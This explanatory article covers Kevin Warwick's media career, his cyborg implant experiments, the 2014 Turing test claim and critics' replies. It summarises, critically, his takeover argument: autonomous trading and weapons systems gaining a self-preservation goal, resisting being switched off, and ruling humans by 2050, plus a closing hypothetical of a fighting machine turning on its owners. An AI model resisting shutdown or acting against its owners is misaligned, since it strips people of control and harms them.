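# Kevin Warwick in television and documentary coverage of cyborgs and AI

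## Who is Kevin Warwick, and how did he become a television figure?

Kevin Warwick (born 1954) is a British engineer who spent most of his career as professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and systems that combine them. He is best known for predicting that machines more intelligent than people will end up controlling them, and for two experiments in which doctors put electronics into his left arm. He was already giving journalists the prediction in 1995. After the first experiment, in 1998, he called himself a cyborg, a being that is part human and part machine. The prediction and the implants led to his appearing on BBC programmes, American news channels and, in 2000, the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, an annual televised series for young people.

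The fullest account of Kevin Warwick's career is the one he gave Tom Abram (2019) in *Professor Kevin Warwick*, an interview for the Archives of IT, a British charity that records the lives of people in computing. Warwick left school at 16 and spent six years in telephone exchanges, first as an apprentice and then as a technician. He taught himself A-level physics from a library textbook in his coffee breaks, took a first-class degree in electrical engineering at Aston University, and went on to a PhD at Imperial College London in computer control, which means using a computer to run something like a heating system or a robot and keep it stable. At Newcastle in the early 1980s he worked on a robot that had to learn to recognise a bolt or a screw in a pot of parts and pick it up. He told Abram that a learning machine "can make decisions that you don't know about", an idea behind much of what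 he later said on television.

Reading hired him in 1988 as professor and head of its Department of Cybernetics. The department had about seven academics and too few students, and by his account it "was not doing particularly well". He had to make the course more interesting and bring in research income. He doesn't say that he planned to use publicity to do this, but a small department in an unfamiliar subject, short of applicants, had good reason to welcome television coverage. A December 2000 profile in Times Higher Education credited him with more than 300 research papers. It also credited him with an experiment suggesting that watching the daytime show *This Morning* did more for IQ than last-minute revision.

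### The argument of *March of the Machines*

Warwick made his case for machine takeover at length in *March of the Machines* (1997), a popular book subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. He published a short version of the argument, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), the day after the book came out.

The argument starts from the claim that people dominate the earth only because of their intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. If something more intelligent than people appears, it could therefore take their place.

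Warwick then argues that machines will become more intelligent than people, even if they don't think as people do and aren't conscious. Andrew (1999) reviewed the slightly revised 1998 edition for *Kybernetes* under the title *In the Mind of the Machine*, and noted that this argument neatly avoids the old philosophical dispute about how far a machine can simulate a mind. Warwick also argues that a brain has little room to expand, whereas machines and networks of machines can expand indefinitely.

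Competition then gives people a motive to hand these machines real power. Andrew reports that the book's financial example is a computer network that deals directly on the stock market, without human checks because they would slow it down. In the military example in Warwick's article, a country builds a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless planes without waiting for a human decision. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy has an intelligent system too. The side with the more intelligent system wins, so both sides have a reason to keep improving theirs.

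According to Andrew's summary, the book attributes the danger to machines that are given a goal of self-preservation or evolve one. Autonomous weapons are likely to have such a goal built in, and a trading network could easily acquire it. Such a machine has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off.

Oddly, Warwick's own reply to "we can always switch it off" hardly uses this step. In the article he says that a country that switched off its military machines would be very vulnerable, and that nobody could switch off the internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. This looks like the stronger half of the argument, because it requires only that people depend on machines too much to switch them off, not that a machine has a will to survive.

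Warwick extrapolates from farming to what may happen after people lose control. People treat less intelligent animals badly, so more intelligent machines may treat people badly. The book's second chapter, "In the Year 2050", describes such a future, and Jim Fehlinger (1999) copied long passages of it from the 1998 edition into a mailing-list post. Machines keep humans as labourers in camps with just enough heat to keep them alive, castrate them, and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. A labourer starts work at 12, is usually worn out by 27 or 28, and is then incinerated. A few wild humans live underground to escape periodic gassings. Andrew describes the chapter as a worst-case scenario, though the passages Fehlinger copied are in a flat present tense, like an eyewitness report.

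Andrew was "generally sympathetic" to the book and thought its warning deserved serious attention, but found two weak points. First, for most of the book Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes his central claim that the more intelligent party will dominate close to a tautology. This leaves open whether machines will gain that power. Second, Andrew thought Warwick had misdescribed the conflict, because a breakaway group of machines would face people working together with machines still on the human side, making a takeover "rather less likely".

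Warwick's predicted dates varied between accounts. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported a talk at the British Association, a science festival, in which Warwick expected a computer to match some human thinking abilities within 50 years and said a takeover might begin by the end of the twenty-first century. Two years later, his book *March of the Machines* had machines fully in charge by 2050. The publisher's description went further and said that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years, which would have been 2007. In October 1999, Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) reported that he expected computers at least as powerful as human brains in 20 to 30 years. Some of the variation comes from reporters and blurb writers, and the forecasts are of slightly different things. But 2050 is Warwick's own date, from the title of a chapter he wrote, and it was the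 one that spread. Sharon Marshall led with it in *In half century computers rule world*, a trade-press interview.

Warwick's remedy changed more than his diagnosis did. In the 1995 talk he mentioned in passing that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". The publisher's description of the 1997 book presents a different answer, an urgent anti-proliferation treaty. After his first implant, he returned to the idea of upgrading people. *Cyborg 1.0*, his February 2000 article for the American magazine *Wired*, proposed linking people to intelligent machines through implants, so that humans and computers would develop together. His claim for the benefits was fairly modest: implants would give people "a chance to hang in there a bit longer". He also expected cyborgs to look down on humans without implants, much as humans have looked down on other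 animals, so by his own account the remedy would protect those who took it and leave everyone else in roughly the position the machines would have left them in.

### What the two implants did

Project Cyborg consisted of two experiments, in 1998 and 2002, and they were very different in difficulty.

The 1998 device was a radio frequency identification (RFID) tag, a chip that responds to a radio signal by sending an identifying number, in a glass capsule about an inch long. The department already had what it called an intelligent building, where doorway sensors detected people's smartcards and a computer logged their movements. Warwick told Abram that the idea came out of a laboratory argument in 1996 or 1997 about putting similar technology inside a person. Sterilising the capsule was awkward, and the first one exploded when the team boiled it. Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, put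 the tag in Warwick's upper left arm in August 1998. They chose an arm because nobody knew how well the signal would carry, and Warwick could wave it if the computer failed to detect him.

According to Warwick (2000), for nine days a voice box said hello when he came through the main entrance, and his laboratory door opened as he approached and the lights came on. The implanted tag did not touch his nervous system and gave the computer only his location. Within days of the operation, The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out that a smartcard in his jacket pocket would have had the same effect. Warwick said his aim was to find out whether information could pass to and from an implant. He also reported feeling unexpectedly close to the computer, and said that when the tag came out he felt as though a friend had died.

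The 2002 experiment did connect to his nerves. In a two-hour operation, surgeons at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford fired an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve of his left arm. According to Selim and Drinkell (2002), in *The Bionic Connection*, the array was about a sixteenth of the size of a dime. Wires ran from it under the skin and came out further up the arm. The computer could read activity in the nerve and send pulses of current back.

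Warwick described to Abram several ways the team used this. Blindfolded, he received pulses from an ultrasonic sensor that came faster as an object got nearer, which let him judge distance somewhat as a bat does. He then went to Columbia University in New York, where the team connected the array to the internet. When he moved his hand, the nerve signals drove a robot hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*. Sensors in the robot's fingertips sent pulses back to his nerve, more frequent as the grip tightened, and he tried to make the hand grip an object with no more force than it needed. Finally, on 10 June 2002, Boulos pushed two electrodes into a nerve of Warwick's wife, Irena, and Warwick felt a pulse when she closed her hand.

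He calls this last test the first electronic communication between two human nervous systems, and compares it to the first telephone call. He also uses the word "telegraph", which is more accurate because each pulse signalled only that a hand had closed. In *Cyborg 1.0* he had hoped to record happiness, pain and the effect of a glass or two of wine, and play them back into the nerve the next day, but he mentioned none of these when he went through the results for Abram in 2019.

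### How an identification tag became world news

The simpler experiment made him famous. Warwick told Abram that he had not expected the coverage in 1998, which he called "way beyond all proportion". He was answering critics at Sussex University, who he said had written about "Warwick and his publicity machine". He said the machine was his sixteen-year-old daughter, who had nothing to do after her exams, so she photocopied some notes about the device and sent them to newspapers.

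Warwick gave this account of himself 21 years later. It is probably true, but it leaves out how well newsrooms already knew him. National newspapers had carried his takeover warning since 1995, the book had come out the year before, and Andrew's review mentions wide coverage of his robots in the press and on BBC television and radio. Warwick also told Abram that the team had discussed putting the tag in a young female research assistant, with the press reaction as one consideration, before he decided that he had to take the risk himself.

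At about the time of the first implant, Warwick's group also had an AI system called Gershwyn that mixed pop music. It produced its own version of a song by Manus, a band made up of Elvis Costello's four younger brothers. Warwick thought a creative machine would be a bigger story than the implant, but "Nobody much was interested in that," he told Abram. Gershwyn did get a line in the Times Higher Education profile two years later. The music project had the same professor behind it, a celebrity connection and arguably a more interesting claim about machine intelligence, but it didn't involve putting anything in a person's body, and it frightened nobody. Warwick's explanation is that science fiction had prepared people for the implant and they were waiting for somebody to do it.

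The tag also suited television producers because it could be demonstrated on request. In *The latest in silicon implants*, Harriet Swain (1998) describes visiting Reading that December, more than three months after the operation. Warwick insisted on giving a tour, carrying the chip from his arm, now mounted on card. Doors opened, lights came on and the building said "Hello Kevin". Swain thought he clearly loved publicity and being interviewed. British reporters and a Japanese television crew also turned up to watch Rogerr, a waist-high robot on wheels, try to follow him round a half-marathon by tracking an infrared transmitter at his waist. The robot picked up infrared from the sun instead and crashed at the kerb.

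Warwick's prediction that people must merge with machines or live under them by 2050 made these demonstrations seem more significant. A door that opens for a man with a chip in his arm is a small piece of building automation, but with that prediction coming from a professor, it looked like a first step toward the future he described. An interviewer could cover both in three minutes. Salon called him the futurist British newspapers were most likely to quote for dire predictions about computers.

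By 2002 Warwick was thinking about how the equipment looked. The original plan had been to implant all the electronics, but a surgeon, Ali Jamous, refused to put anything the size of a cigarette packet into an arm, so the signal-processing hardware had to sit on the forearm. The hospital offered a white plastic housing. Warwick thought it looked horrible, so he went to a digital artist in north London, who built a science-fiction-style gauntlet. He told Abram that it didn't have to look like that, but "let's do it with a little bit of style".

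The BBC filmed the whole of the 2002 operation. In *Don's Diary* (Times Higher Education, 2002), his account of the following days, Warwick wrote that the project cost well over £500,000 and that three technology companies sponsored it. Eight days after the surgery, with his surgeon's permission to announce it, he appeared live on BBC breakfast television and the *Today* programme, then on CNN Headline News and *Canada AM*. He spent the afternoon giving interviews to three British regional stations and a Russian channel. His website crashed under the traffic. The team first tried to read a signal from the implant the following Wednesday.

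## What did viewers see when Warwick was on screen?

Outside the news, viewers mostly saw Warwick with a robot. He took machines onto children's programmes and technology magazine shows, gave interviews to science series and documentaries, and gave five lectures on Channel 4 in 2000. Some of these programmes discussed the idea of machine takeover at length while others barely mentioned it, and very few included anyone alongside him who could dispute it.

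### Machines in the studio

Warwick's television work began with gadgets. For *Jim'll Fix It*, a BBC series that granted children's wishes and ended in 1994, he built a "magic chair" around a robot arm. The chair gave the presenter tea and stored the badges he handed to guests. Warwick also appeared on the programme to help grant a wish about robots.

Gershwyn, the song-mixing program, appeared on *Tomorrow's World*, the BBC's technology magazine. It used a genetic algorithm, a method that produces many candidate solutions, scores them, and combines the best ones to make the next batch. Its standard for a good record came from examples of earlier hits. Warwick thought Gershwyn settled the question of whether machines could be creative. He told Abram that he used to read books that listed creativity among the human brain's advantages over the machine, and thought "what rubbish". In 2019 he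 still counted "showing AI has creativity" among his achievements. A sceptic would reply that recombining the features of past hits is not what people mean by creativity, and viewers couldn't resolve that disagreement by hearing the finished song on television.

Hissing Sid was a student project, a walking robot cat about four feet long and two feet high, named after the noise of its pneumatic legs. It appeared on *Blue Peter*, the BBC's children's magazine programme, but became better known for a dispute over an airline seat. In October 1999 Warwick tried to book it an economy seat from Heathrow to Russia, where he was due to give a lecture tour. *There's no seat for your cybercat, scientist told* (Flanagan, 1999) reported that Warwick told several newspapers British Airways staff had insisted on putting the robot in the hold because of a rule about animals in the cabin. The airline blamed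 a breakdown in communications and said there should have been no problem, since passengers often buy seats for delicate objects. Warwick booked with Aeroflot instead.

Fourteen months later, Times Higher Education said in one sentence of its profile that the cat had so disturbed airline staff that they refused to let it on a flight. The profile omitted the airline's explanation, so a muddle over a booking became a story about people unnerved by a robot.

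### *Future Fantastic* and the "prophet of the robot age"

Warwick was one of seven people interviewed in "I, Robot", the second episode of *Future Fantastic*, a nine-part BBC1 series about science fiction and the science that might follow it. The episode went out on 28 June 1996, the year before Warwick's book. The other interviewees included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, and Hans Moravec, who had been predicting since the 1980s that robots would overtake people. Warwick was therefore not the only one with a dramatic view of the future, and he had little time to explain his. The episode lasted 24 minutes, an average of a little over three minutes per interviewee without allowing for narration.

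The series mattered more to his reputation because its presenter was Gillian Anderson, who was then playing the FBI agent Dana Scully in *The X-Files*. Publicity for Warwick quoted her as calling him "Britain's leading prophet of the robot age". There is little evidence of where the quotation came from. In September 2000, four years after the series, Times Higher Education found it in a Royal Institution pamphlet about his career. Documentary presenters usually read from a script, so if Anderson said it in *Future Fantastic*, a producer probably wrote it. The Royal Institution used it as a credential, and by December the profile was reporting that Warwick hoped his lectures would confirm it.

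### The Christmas Lectures

The Christmas Lectures were probably the longest stretch of British television that Warwick ever had to himself. Broadcasters had shown the lectures every year since the 1966–67 series, according to the Royal Institution's *The origin of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. Times Higher Education's *Lectures might be ghost of Xmas past* (2004) reports that the BBC unexpectedly lost the contract in 2000. Bryson Gore, who designed the demonstrations for many years, said the BBC's production team was "shocked". Warwick's series was therefore the first on Channel 4.

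Accounts of the series disagree on several basic facts, including its title. The December profile in Times Higher Education gave it as "Robots, cyborgs: the future for humans". Six days later, the same newspaper's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) used "The Rise of the Robots", as did its Christmas listings and the production company's own page, Windfall Films' *RI Christmas Lectures 2000*. Theeventual broadcast title was therefore "The Rise of the Robots", and the longer one may have been a working title.

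There were five programmes, although Windfall lists three of an hour each. According to the listings in Times Higher Education, Channel 4 showed the first at 11.30 on Boxing Day morning, the next three at about noon on the following days, and the last at 4.15 on Saturday afternoon. These were good times to reach children at home for the holidays. The Royal Institution also names five lectures: "Anatomy of an android", "Things that think", "Remote robots", "Bionic bodies" and "I, Robot". The catalogue entry at London's Screen Archives, *RI 6 Christmas Lectures Kevin Warwick 2000-1 Rise of the Robots*, lists the second as "Hypersense".

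TheTVDB, a user-edited television database, has synopses of four of the lectures. The synopsis in TheTVDB's *Anatomy of an Android* (2020) matches Windfall's page almost word for word, so all four probably come from the original publicity. They are therefore decent evidence of what each lecture was about and how Channel 4 promoted it, though not of Warwick's exact words.

The first lecture began with androids, machines built to resemble the human body. Its synopsis included the question of who will thrive in the technological world of the future if people have designed robots to be better, faster and stronger than themselves. The third lecture was much less ominous and, according to TheTVDB's *Rise of the Robots* (2020), showed machines that defuse bombs, travel to other planets and let a surgeon operate on a patient on the other side of the world. It also had a live satellite link to a robot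 astronaut intended for space shuttle missions.

Warwick's fourth lecture was about cyborgs. The synopsis in TheTVDB's *Bionic Bodies* (2020) opens with Arnold Schwarzenegger in *The Terminator* and the Borg from *Star Trek*, then notes that people with pacemakers, cochlear implants or replacement limbs are technically cyborgs already. It ends by telling viewers that they may well get the chance to become one. According to a librarian's description in Wellcome Collection's *Royal Institution Christmas lectures for 2000. Pt. 4, Rise of the robots* (2000), the same programme traces the history of medical prosthetics and speculates about their future. Both descriptions may well be accurate, since most of the examples were ordinary medicine, but the word "cyborg" linked them to much stranger figures such as the Terminator and the Borg.

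Warwick returned to the takeover argument in the last lecture. According to TheTVDB's *I, Robot* (2020), he described automated systems that trade on stock markets, run trains and fly passenger aircraft, and considered the danger of giving robots too much power to develop their own intelligence. This is recognisably the argument of *March of the Machines*, which also used the stock-market example. But the synopsis presents the danger as a question and ends by calling this an exciting time for science, whereas the book described humans in labour camps.

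Ralph Rayner, who attended all the lectures with his youngest son, wrote to Times Higher Education in January 2001 that they were balanced, thought-provoking and not sensationalist. This is one audience member's opinion, but he had seen the lectures, whereas the AI society protested before Channel 4 had broadcast any of them.

The danger described in the first lecture also gave young viewers a practical reason to study engineering, since they could then do something about it. Before the broadcasts, Warwick wrote in *The race to control the robot*, an article for a teachers' newspaper, that children who were involved with computers and robotics throughout school would "steer our existence in new directions".

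Warwick repeated the lectures in Japan, China and Korea in 2001, and he continued to have an audience in Asia. Chinese television covered a 2007 competition he ran in which British school teams designed a humanoid robot to dance and then complete an assault course. A talk he gave in Beijing in 2018 reportedly drew a livestream audience of more than 1.14 million. Livestream counts often include people who watched only for a moment, so the figure isn't comparable with a television rating.

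### Chat shows and science fiction

Warwick was also a guest on entertainment programmes, including *Late Night with Conan O'Brien* in the United States, *Richard & Judy* and *Sunday Brunch* in Britain, and the Norwegian talk show *Først & sist*. He did not mind being entertaining. In the Abram interview, he advised young engineers to have some fun and complained that people can make science serious and "cut the humour out of it".

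Warwick's best-documented entertainment appearance is in *Jeremy Clarkson's Inventions That Changed the World*, a 2004 BBC series by the presenter of the motoring show *Top Gear*. The account comes from *Captain Cyborg issues chilling TV warning*, a hostile article in The Register, a British technology news site that had given Warwick that nickname and made a running joke of him. According to the article, Clarkson took a hammer to a laptop, then Warwick appeared, with archive footage of his implant, and described a future in which computers bring about armageddon. The article is a poor guide to his argument because its writer admitted that laughter had drowned out most of what Warwick said.

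The Register's review is a better guide to how the programme treated Warwick. Its main complaint was that Clarkson, who was known for sarcasm, "at no point" used it on his guest. The reviewer wanted to see Warwick harshly challenged, and so had good reason to report any sharp question. But Clarkson was making a light programme about inventions, and a guest with an alarming prediction gave the item on computers a good ending.

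Documentaries often used Warwick to connect science fiction with real research. He appeared in *How William Shatner Changed the World* (2005), about the technology that *Star Trek* inspired. In 2009 he gave interviews for two features on the DVD of *Attack of the Cybermen*, a *Doctor Who* story whose villains have replaced most of their bodies with machinery, and in 2013 he was interviewed for *The Science of Doctor Who*. Experts in such programmes tell viewers how much of the story could come true, and Warwick was one of the few scientists who could answer from personal experience.

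Fewer films were mainly about machine intelligence. *Transcendent Man* (2009) is about Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects people to merge with their machines, which is close to what Warwick himself recommends. Warwick also appears in *Building Gods*, a documentary from the 2000s about machines more intelligent than people. The technology site Motherboard made a film about him.

### The 2014 Turing test announcement

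In June 2014 Warwick made news by announcing that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time, which he called a milestone. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Huma Shah, a researcher and former student of Warwick's, had staged a series of these tests with his help at the Royal Society in London, sixty years after the death of the mathematician Alan Turing. The chats lasted five minutes and could be about anything. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled ten of the thirty judges.

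The pass mark of 30 per cent comes from a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Turing did not describe this as the point at which a machine passes, but Warwick treats it that way. He told Abram that a machine has passed if 30 per cent of the interrogators can't tell that they are talking to one.

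This threshold is lower than it may sound, because judges who simply guessed would be wrong half the time. At 30 per cent, most judges still identify the machine. Goostman met the threshold narrowly and would have fallen below it if two more judges had been correct.

The University of Reading's press release called the result a milestone in computing history, and BBC News's website reported it as a world first. By 9 June, The Guardian was reporting that scientists disputed it.

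Much of the criticism concerned Goostman's persona as a Ukrainian boy. A judge who gets a clumsy or evasive answer from an adult native speaker has good reason to suspect a machine, but would expect the same answer from a child writing in his second language. Warwick told Abram in reply that anyone who converses is some character or other, and that Turing himself thought it better for the machine to pretend to be a particular one. He has a point about pretence, because Turing started from a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. But that man still has to keep up an adult conversation, and Warwick's reply doesn't address the objection that Goostman's persona lowered the standard of conversation the judges expected.

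Critics also said that earlier chatbots had done better. Warwick answered that the earlier tests had restricted the topics, while his judges could ask whatever they liked. This distinction is fair for tests that did restrict topics, but the persona also restricted his own test, since a judge can't expect a thirteen-year-old to know very much.

Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, accused Warwick of exaggerating the Goostman program's significance to the press in 2014. By 2019 Warwick described the result much more modestly. He still said that Goostman had "just about" passed, but that the result depended on the judges and on the people they were comparing it with, who are often poor communicators themselves. He called the test "a nice test of conversation, but nothing more" and said that human-level intelligence would need something far more difficult.

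### Who could answer him

News coverage gave critics their best opportunity to respond, because a claim like the Goostman result is specific enough to check and other journalists had a reason to check it. But the replies came after the first headlines, often in different outlets. The following year, long after most of the audience had moved on, Warwick and Shah published all of Goostman's conversations in a journal, which let anyone judge the chatbot's performance.

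The Christmas Lectures were at the other extreme, with a single speaker addressing an audience of children for five programmes, so the specialists who objected had to do so in a newspaper. *Future Fantastic* included other specialists, but in that kind of series the producers choose the extracts, and the interviewees don't usually get to question each other.

On a chat show, normally only the host can challenge a scientist, because producers pick guests for variety. Radio producers did the same. When Warwick appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Midweek* in 2014, the other guests included the actress Rachael Stirling and Roger Bannister, the first man to run a mile in under four minutes. Bannister was also a neurologist, which made him unusually well qualified to ask about electrodes in a nerve. When Warwick described their meeting to Abram, he recalled telling his childhood hero that he had been dying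 to meet him, and hearing Bannister say the same.

His appearance at the World Science Festival in New York in 2009 was closer to a debate. He shared the stage with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hod Lipson, who both knew the subject well enough to disagree with him on the spot. The broadcaster Faith Salie and the actress Mary McDonnell also took part. McDonnell played the president in *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series about a war between humans and the machines they built.

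## Why did scientists and technology journalists object, and what did Warwick reply?

Most programmes gave Warwick's critics no chance to answer him, so the critics made their case in newspapers and on websites. Some objected to his representing AI at all, others thought his experiments proved very little, and a few mainly wanted to make fun of him. Warwick replied to much of this, but he often defended his publicity when the complaint was about his evidence.

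### Whether he spoke for AI

The most formal protest came from the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (SSAISB), which its committee described as Britain's largest and oldest AI society. Colton (2000) wrote *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on the committee's behalf a few days before Channel 4 began showing the Christmas Lectures. He grouped Warwick with Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who argues that computers will never be intelligent, and called both men "computologers", who use computer science to tell the future much as astrologers use astronomy. He accepted that Warwick was entitled to his beliefs, but objected that the public saw Warwick as an AI expert and would take his opinion for that of the field.

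Colton had no survey of what most AI researchers believed, and he qualified his claim, writing that Warwick's views were "in many respects" far from the majority view. Times Higher Education left out those three words when it quoted him in a news story that ran alongside his article.

According to the news story, the committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution's description of Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. It was also thinking about holding a "robots won't rule" conference. Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, said it had received 28 complaints, a number of which looked remarkably similar. He called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said "a certain sector" of robotics had it in for him. Warwick dismissed the protest, saying the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people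 about science".

Warwick's reply does not answer the objection, since a lecturer can excite children and still give them the wrong idea of what researchers think. Winter gave a better reply when he said that the lectures were not a showcase for Warwick's own research, and that if they were a general introduction to robotics, Warwick's opinions about the future mattered less. That seems true of most of the series, but not of the last lecture, which returned to the takeover argument.

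Ralph Rayner, the father who defended the lectures in Times Higher Education, wrote that the Christmas Lectures had inspired his interest in science more than 30 years before. He found it sad that academics seemed "invariably" to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience, and he hoped the Royal Institution would not let the SSAISB influence its choice of lecturers. He also denied that the lectures were "sensationalist", a word Colton's article doesn't contain. He did not address Colton's subject, which was Warwick's standing among AI researchers.

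Colton wrote that AI researchers avoided long-term predictions to discourage people such as Warwick, and got on with proving theorems, finding protein structures and beating chess grandmasters. This is a respectable habit for scientists, but it weakened the society's position, because a producer who wanted a programme about the long-term future could only invite people who were willing to predict it. Colton came close to admitting this when he said AI researchers had been mistaken to leave the computologers largely unchallenged.

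### His own field

Some scientists called Warwick a "buffoon", according to a Times Higher Education profile that did not name them. He was unfazed, and suggested it was arrogant to argue that people would always be more intelligent than machines.

The insult is hard to reconcile with his record as a control engineer. He had developed a new kind of self-tuning controller, a program that adjusts its own settings as it learns how the equipment it controls behaves. Imperial College and the Czech Academy of Sciences had both awarded him higher doctorates by the time he was 40, and in 2001 he sat on the panel that graded British university research in electrical and electronic engineering. Even The Register's *World's first cyborg* (2000), an early sceptical article, called his academic pedigree "impeccable". Its narrower criticism was that the reporter could find no academic papers to back up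 his more futuristic experiments.

Control engineering overlaps with AI, and Warwick had published work on using neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to control machinery. The 1999 *Guinness Book of Records* credited him with the first robot learning experiment over the internet, in which a robot at Reading learned to move about without hitting things and then taught another robot in New York State. So he knew something about AI, but this work gave him no special knowledge of whether machines would one day be more intelligent than people, and it isn't obvious that any other specialism would have.

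Warwick's critics put surprising effort into counting his papers. He claimed more than 300. The Register's *Reg jealous of my success, claims Captain Cyborg* reported that a search had found fewer than 50. Idiolect's *"I, cyborg" Kevin Warwick*, a blogger's account of a lecture he gave to a university law department, said the 300 included conference posters and letters to the *Sunday Times*. Warwick replied by documenting his output at great length in his 2002 memoir, *I, Cyborg*. Engineers publish much of their work at conferences, which many journal indexes leave out, so Warwick and The Register could both have counted honestly. Neither total shows how many of the papers were about AI.

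Blay Whitby of Sussex University made a more serious criticism in February 2000, which The Register quoted. Before there was any science of flight, he said, people strapped on feathered wings and jumped off towers, and nobody saw the results as serious progress. He thought Warwick's subjects were at a similarly early stage and that the public should listen to "the serious scientists" instead of the "tower jumpers". Warwick told The Guardian in 2001 that most of the media reported his work accurately, and that by "putting myself out on a limb" he probably made a few people jealous. Jealousy may explain some of his critics' tone, but whether Whitby's comparison is sound doesn't depend on his motives.

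### The badge and the nerve

The 1998 RFID implant was the easiest to criticise. The Christian Science Monitor said at once that a card in Warwick's pocket would do the same job, and Radford (1998) pointed out in *Cyborg scientist opens a door to the future* that smart cards, smart buildings and silicon implants already existed. Colton wrote that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have worked unless Warwick intended to walk around naked, and thought the experiment trivialised important technology such as pacemakers. London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* granted that automatic doors could help somebody with a severe disability, but said the chip could go in the person's wheelchair.

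Warwick's stated aim, to find out whether a signal would pass to and from an implant, was reasonable for a small engineering test, but he needed a separate argument for calling himself a cyborg. According to *Why I'm not impressed with Professor Cyborg* (Green, 2002), Warwick argued in *I, Cyborg* that people with pacemakers or cochlear implants are not real cyborgs, because their devices repair a defect while his gave him new abilities. But the publicity for his own Christmas Lectures had counted people with pacemakers as cyborgs, and the 1998 tag gave him an ability that his colleagues already had if they carried their smartcards.

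An implant does have one clear advantage over a badge, because it is harder to lose or take away. In August 2002, after the murder of two girls in the English town of Soham, Warwick reportedly offered to implant a tracking device in an 11-year-old girl in case someone abducted her. Many worried parents liked the idea, but children's charities, including Barnardo's, criticised it, and it did not go ahead. The 1998 experiment was little help here, because its tag worked only with sensors in the doorways of one building, and finding a missing child would have required a far longer range.

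The electrode array of 2002 could read signals from a nerve, which a badge can't do. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who wrote The Guardian's "Bad Science" column, wrote about Warwick in April 2004 under the headline "The Return of Captain Cyborg". In an interview published by the University of Reading, Warwick complained that the newspaper's Bad Science columnist had said he could have put the nerve implant in his front pocket. He called the piece "factually incorrect" and said he had tried in vain to get it corrected. The wording of the remark comes from Warwick's account. He was right to object if Goldacre did write that about the nerve implant, but the remark was fair if it was about the 1998 tag.

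Idiolect asked a better question, why Warwick needed surgery when electrodes on the skin could have recorded the signals equally well. This is a strong objection when the task is opening and closing a robot hand, since powered artificial hands already worked from muscle signals picked up at the skin. Warwick told Abram that the array picked up nerve signals, which are different from muscle signals and noise. That difference matters much more to somebody studying nerves than to a viewer watching a robot hand close.

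The same blogger complained that nobody had peer-reviewed the implant experiments and that Warwick presented no tests for nerve damage. Later publications addressed both complaints. His team published the nerve experiment in *Archives of Neurology* in October 2003, and a 2009 paper reported that tests of his hand function had found no measurable side effect.

Specialists also doubted the operation's scientific value. New Scientist's *Nerve implant experiment "a gimmick"* (2002) reported that experts in medical bioengineering had dismissed it, with one saying it would contribute nothing to neuroscience. Warwick's team had already said in a statement that it hoped the work would benefit people with spinal injuries. In 2019 Warwick told Abram that five or six paralysed people had since used the same type of implant, for example to control a robot hand or move a cursor. This is good evidence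 that the implant was useful, but weaker evidence for the value of his own experiment, because researchers in Utah had designed the implant and others could have tried it in patients without him.

Green joked that Warwick's apparatus included "surreptitiously obtained" electrodes intended for cats. Warwick's own account was somewhat similar. He told Abram that researchers had used the arrays only in the nerves of chickens, and that to get them he "had to sign a little note" saying his team wouldn't use them in human studies. Peter Teddy, the consultant neurosurgeon he approached in Oxford, was willing to go ahead.

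### Small machines and large predictions

Warwick's forecasts often reached the public together with a small robot. Tech Monitor reported that he told a British Association conference that robots could be as intelligent as people within 15 years, and could decide to destroy people soon afterwards. It also described seven little robots from his laboratory that looked like "desktop tricycles for mice". They behaved unpredictably, running away from anyone who approached or travelling in file like ducks. The robots may have made the forecast more vivid, but unpredictable behaviour does not require intelligence, and they gave no reason to believe that robots could match people within 15 years.

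Critics raised the same difficulty with the nerve implant. Warwick suggested in *I, Cyborg* that signals sent into the nervous system might produce a sensation like that of drinking bourbon, rum or coffee. In *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, a hostile review for The Independent, Arthur (2002) replied that these drinks change the chemistry of the brain and that stimulating nerves can't imitate this. Green asked why Warwick believed that moods passed through the motor nerves of the arm. The experiment gave them no reason to change their minds, because Warwick and his wife exchanged only a pulse each time one of them closed a hand. Warwick acknowledged in the book that further studies would be necessary.

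His critics could be careless as well. The Register's *Captain Cyborg becomes nutritionist and mind-reader in one day* mocked his plan to sense distance like a bat and asked how a chip in an arm could improve hearing in an ear. Warwick didn't need better hearing, because the ultrasonic sensor sent its signals to the nerve in his arm.

Warwick came to see the robot's crash in the half-marathon as evidence. Its student builders had programmed it to stay two metres behind the infrared transmitter on his waist, but it could not tell the transmitter from any other infrared source. When it detected the sun, Warwick told Abram, it went "hurtling off" to try to get two metres away from that instead. Some of the students were in tears. The Register made fun of his robots' failures, and seems to have been referring to this one when it joked about a machine that did nothing when it was supposed to be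 running down a road.

In 2019 Warwick counted the robot among the achievements he was "probably" not supposed to be proud of. He said it "was just trying to do what we wanted it to do", but what it did was not what they really wanted. His point was sounder than the people who joked about the robot allowed. The students wanted the robot to follow a man, but the rule they gave it worked only when nothing else nearby gave off enough infrared to draw it away, so the robot could go wrong while obeying the rule. Warwick described a military version of the problem to Abram, in which a fighting machine learns for itself who its enemies are and concludes that they include its owners. He added that such a machine wouldn't have to be very intelligent.

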